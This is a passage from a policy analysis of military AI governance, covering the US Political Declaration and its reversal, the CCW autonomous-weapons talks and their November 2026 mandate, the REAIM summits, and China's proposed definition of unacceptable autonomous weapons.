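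The declaration was weakened before other states endorsed it. CNAS noted that provisions on nuclear weapons in the original version had been removed. The first version, printed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, also called for discussion of how to apply the practices to arms exports, but the final text has no such clause. Guzman and Meyer would expect states to get more demanding content in return for leaving a text non-binding. Washington instead ended up with a non-binding text that was less demanding than the first version, though a longer list of endorsers has some value of its own.

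### Practical norms or a diversion

Horowitz has defended this approach since leaving government. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, he and Kahn argue that armed forces are already adopting AI, some with haphazard policies and others with none. They say these forces want to learn how to use it safely and effectively. Diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly since the 2010s, and the rules that emerge may not fit the systems that armies field. Practical exchanges could prevent accidents in the meantime. The Declaration's endorsers were holding some of these exchanges, and Horowitz and Kahn would like other countries to continue them now that Washington has stepped back.

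This argument holds for safety. An army has its own reasons to test its weapons, because a faulty one may kill its soldiers. Promises to test and train are therefore close to what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, and a rival can believe them without much proof. But the rival learns very little about restraint from them, because a government that planned to deploy autonomous weapons as widely as possible would also want them to work.

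On the day Washington released the first version of the declaration, Klare objected in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that any state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". That is true, and it would be partly true of a CCW protocol as well, since the convention has no inspectors. But a protocol would give other states a legal ground for complaint. Such a ground proved useful when Washington and London confronted Moscow over biological weapons.

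The more serious charge is that the Declaration diverted governments from a treaty. Shannon Bugos, Klare's colleague, said it was motivated by the CCW talks, where many states had called for a binding ban while the United States resisted negotiations. CNAS, which was friendlier to the text, described the "responsible use" approach as a softer alternative to the bans the United States had historically resisted, and noted that the Declaration set out this approach ahead of new UN discussions. Human Rights Watch said Washington had opposed new law for years and had argued for voluntary commitments instead, including a code of conduct it proposed in 2021.

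These are outsiders' accounts, however. American officials do not appear to have called the Declaration an alternative to a treaty, although they did describe the cluster munitions policy that way. Steene and Jenks never present it as a reason to avoid a treaty, and endorsing states promise in the text to promote its measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". A government that wanted to use the Declaration against a treaty could have left that clause out, though some states may have endorsed the Declaration only because the clause was included.

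Endorsers' later actions are better evidence, and they mostly count against diversion. Austria introduced a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2023 and a few months later agreed to help chair one of the Declaration's working groups. Spain, which had also called for binding negotiations, endorsed the Declaration. Both governments apparently saw no conflict between supporting the Declaration and seeking a treaty. Support for a treaty also grew, from at least 70 countries in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, to 130 in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

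A voluntary text could still have helped hesitant governments avoid choosing a side, and the total doesn't measure how firmly each country supports a treaty. But if Washington meant the Declaration to draw states away from talks on a binding treaty, it had little visible success. The American refusal to negotiate, which predated the Declaration, was a much larger obstacle.

### The reversal

In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first meeting of endorsing states. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The process stopped in 2025 after the change of administration, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Continued discussion was one of the few commitments outsiders could check, and it lapsed within about a year of the meeting.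 The Declaration has no withdrawal clause, so the new administration did not have to give notice.

In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported the previous one. The new resolution arranged a three-day meeting in Geneva for informal exchanges and did not regulate anything. In explaining its vote, the United States nevertheless warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and American forces, and objected on grounds of sovereignty and innovation. The following February, it also did not endorse the text of the third REAIM summit.

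Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 for what the administration calls the Department of War. Defense One (2026) quotes a section heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The strategy requires the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. This clause is aimed at suppliers, and it soon led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the company's own limits on military use. It also slightly changes the standard for everyone else, since the 2020 principles and the directive hold the armed forces to a stricter standard than the law does. For example, fielding an autonomous weapon without the senior review would breach the directive but would not necessarily be unlawful.

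The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles are not statutes, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of both, although it is not clear that Hegseth intended the board to handle decisions about weapons.

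Three days later, at a SpaceX site in Texas, Hegseth declared, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to the news site Techdatorom (2026). "Equitable" is one of the five principles, but Hegseth seems to have meant diversity policies. The principle concerns unintended bias, which can also be a technical fault. For example, a targeting system trained mainly on images of one region may make more mistakes in another.

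President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum replaces a Biden memorandum on the same subject and speeds up the adoption of AI. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders responsible for ensuring they are used lawfully.

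In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz found more continuity than change on paper and thought it sensible to update the directive because the technology had moved on. He was less sure that anyone would trust the Trump White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, wanted Congress to write the main elements into law, including the revised rules on weapons, to make them a credible commitment.

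The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that hasty changes would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American bases or overflights. He added that an adversary could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. These are reasons for the United States to keep its safeguards even if no rival reciprocates.

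### What is still in force

The 90 days ended in early September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that a rival can read, though American officials may be working from a different one. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A narrower definition could exempt many weapons from the senior review without changing the review itself.

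The Pentagon does not seem to have formally withdrawn its ethical principles, and the 2023 directive still makes them a condition for AI in weapons. But the January strategy requires the department's chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, according to the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Officials could do this by reinterpreting the principles, and outsiders might never find out.

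In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would also specify what human judgement requires, including ways for operators to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets. The military would have to record failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang considers the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

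The senators' draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and proposes a new command for them. Hegseth announced plans for such a command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to propose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October that year (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

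None of this breaches Directive 3000.09, which never ruled out fielding autonomous weapons in large numbers. But the command will put the senior review under pressure that it did not face in 2019, when no weapon had needed it. Because the command must build forces quickly, it will have reasons to seek waivers or classify its weapons as semi-autonomous. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request also cuts funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The directive relies on that office to set standards for realistic trials and judge whether weapons meet them. A rival can see this cut more easily than any individual review because budgets are public.

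### Chinese readings of American principles

After the third REAIM summit in February 2026, the journalist Jin Liang harshly criticised American motives in Beijing Daily. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the article. Jin argues that Washington fears international rules would slow its development of military AI and erode its lead. According to Jin, it therefore prefers rules made with allies in a "small circle", keeps its position on autonomous weapons ambiguous and presents itself as a "responsible user of AI" while avoiding real constraints. Jin thinks this image helps Washington shift pressure onto competitors.

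Some of this criticism fits the record. The directive bans no weapon, the Declaration repeated policies the Pentagon already had, and the United States wrote the first version alone. NSPM-11 praises the American military as the most moral in history and accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The charge that this was a small circle is weaker, since CNAS noted that the Declaration's endorsers went well beyond America's treaty allies. By the time Jin wrote, Hegseth's strategy had dismissed much of the earlier language as idealism, so the criticism fits the 2023 policy better.

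Jin also says frankly that China did not sign the summit text because it found "responsible use" too vague, thought the rules might lock in a Western lead, and wanted room to develop its own military AI while catching up. The last reason closely resembles the motive Jin attributes to Washington. Jin's newspaper article shows that American principles had failed to reassure at least one part of the audience they might have influenced, though a single article does not establish what Chinese leaders believe.

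### What a rival should have concluded

In 2023 a defence ministry in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably have expected the United States to test and supervise its autonomous weapons. It should also have expected the United States to build them, because the directive explains how to get permission. Reading "responsible use" as a promise of restraint would have been a mistake. In November of that year, while countries were still endorsing the Declaration, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported on a US programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems.

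The United States gave up almost nothing by launching the Declaration, because it already had the kind of review process that an endorsing country without one would have had to create. The Declaration should therefore have changed a rival's estimate of American restraint very little. The rival still had some reason to join talks on military AI, since officials who know each other's procedures are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

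The US vote against the resolution in October 2025 revealed more about the country's intentions than the Declaration had, because supporting the resolution would have committed it to so little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of governments that intend restraint would vote for a three-day meeting, and so would 85% of those that don't. A rival that initially saw a 0.3 probability that the United States intended restraint would raise it only to about 0.32 after a vote in favour, but would lower it to 0.125 after a vote against.

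This gives the rival view only limited support. The Trump administration objected to the UN's role as much as to limits on AI, and two months later it voted for the first time against the annual resolution on cluster munitions. The earlier vote may mainly reflect hostility to UN disarmament work. American commanders still have strong practical reasons to want weapons they can control, whoever is president.

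The case against relying on the texts themselves is stronger. The Declaration's meetings stopped after the first change of government. The directive has a better record, since the first Trump administration made only administrative changes to it in 2017, but keeping it was easy while no weapon needed senior review. Its revised wording will be the first real test. If the new text keeps both reviews and narrows the waiver while the Autonomous Warfare Command is demanding speed, a rival would have better evidence of restraint than anything Washington published in 2023. Wider exemptions would suggest that Washington accepted the reviews only while they caused no delays.

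Passing the Senate's text would also be worth more than another declaration, because a later defence secretary could not cancel a statute by memo. A president could still find an exception, as one did to the law on cluster munitions when Ukraine needed shells. A domestic statute would also give Beijing and Moscow no right to demand American compliance, which would require an agreement with them.

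## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the forums that compete with them

An agreement on autonomous weapons that binds the United States, Russia and China would most likely have to come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). All three belong to it, and each can block a decision there. The parties have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. They agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 and a longer set of "elements of an instrument" in September 2026, but neither text creates a legal duty. At the Review Conference in November 2026, most of the parties wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on the elements, but they did not get one.

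### How consensus works in the CCW

The main text of the CCW bans no particular weapon. States add a protocol for each type, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has 111 parties (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026) and is often cited as a ban that came before anyone used the weapon. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Løvold calls this record "legislative paralysis" in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

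Consensus means that a proposal passes only if no party objects, so one objection can block a proposal with 127 supporters. The rule covers procedure as well as substance. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure in 2024 only if the parties restricted observers, and the annual meeting had to go ahead informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. At the Review Conference a year later, the parties could not agree on an agenda.

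A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States and Russia could let the other parties write one and avoid any legal duty by staying out. Their veto spares them the stigma and diplomatic pressure that would follow if the main forum for autonomous weapons adopted a ban. Experience with cluster munitions suggests that this pressure would be real but modest.

Consensus has one advantage for the treaty's supporters. If the talks do adopt a text, every major military power taking part has accepted it, so its opponents cannot easily dismiss it later as the work of campaigners.

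### From the guiding principles to draft elements

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them. The group agreed on ten principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it over two and a half years.

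The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 gives a fair idea of which principles became wording that a treaty could use.

| Guiding principle of 2019 | Counterpart in the draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons | Nearly the same sentence |
| People stay responsible, because accountability cannot pass to machines | Nearly the same sentence |
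| Armed forces operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control | The same phrase, as something states "must" ensure |
| States determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | The same test, but as a "should", with a further review after major modifications |
| Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures to achieve it |
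| Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design and testing | Provisions on realistic testing, training and bias |
| The technology should not be anthropomorphised | Only a related statement that the law places duties on people and states, "not on machines" |
| States should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation | None |
| States should consider how the technology could help them obey the law | None |
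| Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses | None |
| The CCW is an appropriate forum | Only a bracketed reference to its scope |

Six of the eleven principles have a clear counterpart in the draft, four of them with almost unchanged wording. The draft also contains much that the principles lacked. It defines the weapons, prohibits using them if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", and calls for limits on how long, how widely and against which targets they operate. It would also stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. India's ambassador said in September 2026 that the draft's elements "build upon and concretize" the principles, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the UN's automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

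This is the best evidence in the AI field that voluntary principles can supply text for a binding agreement, but the principles may have contributed less than the table suggests. Some of the wording predates them, such as the test for new weapons, which comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The principles kept most fully in the draft mostly restate the law or describe ordinary good practice, and the experts had to work out the actual limits afterwards. The draft's provisions on unintended bias, training and deactivation also resemble the American principles of 2020 and the Political Declaration, so the 2019 text was probably not the only source.

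The principles have lasted well. The United States accepted them under the first Trump administration and the elements under the second, and Russia accepted both texts despite fighting a major war in between. But neither text required a government to give up a weapon, so a rival can infer little from governments' continued support for them.

### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September and adopted its report by consensus late on the final day. Its definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, regardless of what their designers intended them for. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific targets and the time. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if officers pick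 out a particular enemy formation, but inside it if they name a class of targets and the system decides which members of that class to strike.

This was a real advance, because a rule is hard to write, let alone check, if states disagree about which weapons it covers. The American delegation said such a definition had "long eluded us".

The report was weaker in other respects. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental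 changes "at last minute". Some of the deleted terms were among the easier parts of the text to check, since engineers can test whether a system is reliable and whether it records how it chose a target.

Some governments accepted the non-binding elements on the condition that they would not lead to binding rules. Türkiye joined the consensus but put on record that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has. Its delegate added that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. More governments supported using the elements as a basis for binding talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on that basis, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Those states were referring to versions that predated the final cuts.

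### Whether existing law is enough

The main argument against a treaty is that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Whatever the technology, it requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military advantage, and to take precautions. An officer who releases a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer already breaks the law if both are likely to be in its path. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

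The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that the law applies but wants rules that go beyond it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. They would have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, because it is then illegal to attack that soldier. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

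Its second proposal is to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can lose their military character quickly. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying ordinary passengers by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained such a limit, but the draft report of July 2026 did not.

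Supporters of relying on existing law exposed a weakness in their own argument. Türkiye said that it has not joined the 1977 protocol, which contains many of the detailed rules on targeting, and that it accepts the elements only to the extent of its own obligations. The United States has not joined the protocol either. Existing law therefore differs somewhat from one country to another, which is the "myriad of national approaches" that Austria warned about. In September, the American delegation asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified systems.

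Both sides thus accept that the law needs clarifying, but they disagree about whether the clarification should be binding. The American case for guidelines is respectable on this point, because governments can revise them as the technology changes and follow them without waiting for ratification. But clarifying the present law will not produce a ban on targeting people, because that would be a new rule.

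### The proposals before the November conference

The Review Conference opened on 16 November with several proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol negotiated within a year. They argued that the group should settle its remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than repeat the same discussions. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, had circulated a draft mandate that allowed two years. The American paper proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

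| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal form stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Britain, France and Germany proposed that states negotiate an instrument and decide later whether it would be legally binding. France's delegate had already said in September that a negotiating mandate would be acceptable, but that France would work towards one everybody could support. The proposal would have committed states to negotiate while letting the United States keep arguing for guidelines.

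By the middle of the week, 98 states had spoken in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That was more than three-quarters of the number of CCW parties, but the consensus rule still applied. Russia had already said in September that the group "should remain a forum for discussions". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections and ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

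Russia was not the only state to object. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, said "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate". A summary by the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate for a binding ban. The final document does not record who objected or why. Consensus tends to hide opposition, because a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another objects.

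### What the mandate requires

Under the adopted mandate, the group must draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report, the group will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

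The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress when the parties meet on 10–12 November 2027, and the final report is due at their 2028 meeting. 日本時事新聞 gives an estimated cost of $348,700 for one year's ten-day programme, a tiny fraction of what any major power spends on the weapons themselves. The twenty days planned over two years are fewer than the seven countries wanted in 2027 alone.

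The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the absence of the word "protocol". In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty, but it knew from the start that it was writing one. The experts in Geneva will have to draft text without knowing whether it will bind anyone, and a government that would accept "should" in guidelines might fight hard over "must" in a protocol.

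The mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements and allowed three years. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The deadline is the one Schialer proposed, and the number of meeting days is the one the United States proposed. The legal form is close to what Britain, France and Germany had suggested, but it omits the commitment to negotiate that they had included.

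The clause on legal form matters most for whether voluntary principles replace a binding agreement. Any single party can stop the group from recommending either a protocol or guidelines in 2028. Supporters of a treaty therefore also have a veto, which they could use as 50 states did against the weak cluster munitions protocol in 2011. Each side can hold out in the hope that the other will accept its preferred form rather than end up with no agreement. But delay hurts supporters of a treaty more, because the armed forces of the states that oppose one can keep buying autonomous weapons in the meantime.

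### Whether the choice is a treaty or nothing

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. Løvold quotes the campaign calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". In September, Panama's delegate similarly said that five days of meetings a year would be enough if the group was only going to repeat itself.

Several governments think states need not choose between binding and voluntary rules. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but is open to combining it with politically binding parts. For example, a short protocol might prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, while separate guidelines on testing could change as the technology does. That would address the American point about flexibility and keep the legal duty. India would like states to compare how they apply the guiding principles and the new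 elements at home, which they could begin at once. The United States has also suggested voluntary exchanges on national practice, which it considers useful whatever else happens.

Supporters of a combined approach are right that a treaty and guidelines can coexist, as they often do. Campaigners worry that governments will spend the available days on guidelines and leave the binding part until every state is ready, which would let the states that oppose it delay it indefinitely. Austria's delegate said in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". A combined approach would be more reassuring if the binding part had its own deadline, but the November mandate does not set one.

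### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained.

The resolution only calls on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". It leaves the matter in the CCW, where four of the five states that voted against it are parties and have a veto. It also does not say that the instrument should be binding, so a government that preferred guidelines could vote for it in good conscience. The United States preferred guidelines but voted against it, which suggests that it objected to committing to negotiations at all, though it may also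 have disliked the Assembly directing the CCW.

The wording has nevertheless become firmer. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes the previous year's resolution, which 156 states supported in committee, as asking the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly also held its own consultations in New York under a 2024 resolution, and in den Bosch went there to explain his group's work.

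If the Geneva talks fail, the UN General Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself. It took a similar step in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty and the Assembly adopted the text by vote a few days later. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would have wide membership, but the United States and Russia would probably not join.

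### A treaty outside the UN, and a route inside the CCW

Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as they did in the Oslo process on cluster munitions. The dozen or so opponents that Edwards mentions would not have to take part. The negotiations would probably move much faster than those in Geneva, and the text could include the ban on targeting people that the elements lack.

Opponents of a treaty prefer the CCW. Russia calls it the best possible platform and says that discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. Some states that don't want to block a treaty also prefer the CCW. South Africa wants a clear negotiating mandate, but warned in September against moving the talks because several competing processes could deepen divisions. South Korea and Japan stress that rules are effective only if the major powers take part. This concern is serious because two of their neighbours,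 North Korea and Russia, voted against the October resolution. A treaty without those two would bind Japan but leave their weapons unregulated.

The argument is less decisive than it sounds, because a CCW protocol would not bind Russia or North Korea either unless they joined it, and North Korea is not a party to the convention. The CCW's advantage is continued contact with powers that might join some day, but that contact becomes less valuable with each year they refuse.

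Shaffer and Pollack's third hypothesis, about weaker states, only partly fits this case. These states have turned to the General Assembly, as the hypothesis predicts, but they want hard law, while the United States offers guidelines.

In September, Panama mentioned another possibility, Article 8 of the CCW, which allows any party to propose a protocol and requires the UN to convene a conference on it if a majority of the parties agree. The 70 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties. But the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which negotiators adopted by consensus in 1980, so an opponent could still try to block the final text. A majority could at least force negotiations to begin, and opponents would then have to reject a finished treaty in public to stop it.

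### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce only voluntary texts. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in 2023. Companies and researchers attend alongside governments. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and software that advises commanders. This breadth is their main attraction, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that recommends targets to a human officer.

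About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the text of the first summit. A similar number endorsed the text agreed in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did.

The decline from about 60 endorsements to 35 weakens the usual case for voluntary principles, which is that powerful states will accept them when they refuse a treaty. It also makes the American position in Geneva harder to take at face value, because Washington declined a non-binding text on responsible military AI in February and told the CCW in November that a non-binding text was the best outcome. Positioning is not the only possible explanation, since the summit's text was broader and in the CCW the United States could refuse any sentence it disliked. Still,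 a rival could reasonably ask which non-binding text Washington would endorse.

REAIM does not seem to have drawn much support away from a treaty. The Netherlands started the summits and also chaired the expert group whose elements 76 states now want to use as a basis for negotiation. Dutch officials evidently thought they could do both. The Geneva talks had more attention in 2026 than ever before, and the obstacle there was a veto, though the summits may have absorbed some diplomatic attention that the talks needed.

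### Did endorsers of the Political Declaration stop supporting a treaty?

If the American Political Declaration had displaced a treaty, its endorsers should have begun to move away from negotiations. The October vote allows a rough check. Of the UN's 193 members, 30 voted against the resolution, abstained or did not vote. Four of these, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and China, never endorsed the Declaration. Even if the other 26 all had, more than half of the Declaration's 58 endorsers must have voted for the resolution. The true share is probably much higher, since many of the states that did not vote are likely to have been small countries that miss votes on other subjects too.

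An endorser whose position had shifted would most likely abstain, because abstaining offends neither Washington nor the treaty's supporters. Only nine states abstained, and one of them was China, which is not an endorser, so at most eight endorsers can have shifted to abstaining.

This is good evidence that endorsing the Declaration did not end support for negotiations. It is weaker evidence of support for a *binding* result, because the resolution left that open. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but that total alone does not show whether any of the Declaration's 58 endorsers are among them, since more than 60 countries are outside the count. Some endorsers are included, however. Austria, for example, endorsed the Declaration and later joined the seven countries that asked for a protocol within a year.

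Other endorsers are more cautious. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" and not legally binding provisions, and Britain and Germany backed the formula that left the question of legal force open. Their alliance with the United States explains this caution at least as well as the Declaration does. All three had looked for a middle way in the cluster munitions talks, long before the Declaration existed, and Japan justified its 2024 position by the need to include the major powers, without relying on the Declaration. The Declaration may still have made such positions more comfortable by giving these governments something to cite.

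## China's pledges on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions

China never endorsed the American Political Declaration, and it abstained when the UN voted on autonomous weapons in October 2026. Yet in 2018 it became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to call for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. It has also agreed with the United States that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments have little evidence to judge these promises by, because China publishes much less than the Pentagon about how it reviews new weapons.

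### A ban on use but not development

China backed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), which it gave to the CCW's fifth review conference. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva said it wanted a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for swarms of autonomous drones.

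Treaties that ban using a weapon but not developing it are not unusual. Examples include the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which also bans transferring the lasers and which China treats as a model. A practical argument for leaving development out is that AI is dual-use, so negotiators would struggle to define which research was illegal.

But an army that is allowed to build, test and store a weapon can use it at short notice, which gives its rivals a reason to prepare the same weapon. A ban on use also leaves outsiders with little to check in peacetime. They would learn of a breach only after an attack, and only if they could establish that no person had chosen the target.

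### The five traits of an unacceptable weapon

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's sixth review conference. China's ambassador, Li Song, called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate the military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021). The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quotes Li as opposing the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority".

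The more useful document is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic traits, which China had first listed in 2018:

1. It carries a sufficient lethal payload.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
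3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested that states work towards a legal ban on weapons with all five traits. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control and comply with humanitarian law, and a person must be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons.

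### The definition applied to a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In the 1990s, China bought a loitering munition called the Harpy from Israel, which searches for enemy radars. Suppose an operator can call back a similar munition by radio, but the enemy jams the radio link.

| Trait | Operator can recall the munition | Jamming has cut the link |
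|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | No | Only if the link was down from the start |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No, it attacks radars | No |
| Learns beyond expectations | No, its software is fixed | No |

The munition with a working link has one of the five traits. It counts as acceptable if its operators use it lawfully, even though nobody approves the target it hits. The jammed munition has two or three traits, so the proposed ban would not cover it either, but it isn't acceptable by China's standard because no one can suspend it. The working paper does not say what should happen to weapons that fall between the two categories. This gap is serious because jamming is common in war and armies want drones that can keep operating without a link.

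China would give up almost nothing by promising not to use weapons with all five traits. Such a weapon would attack anyone, not respond to its owner's orders and change in ways its owner had not foreseen. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that might attack their own troops. A manufacturer could also avoid the definition just by adding an off switch.

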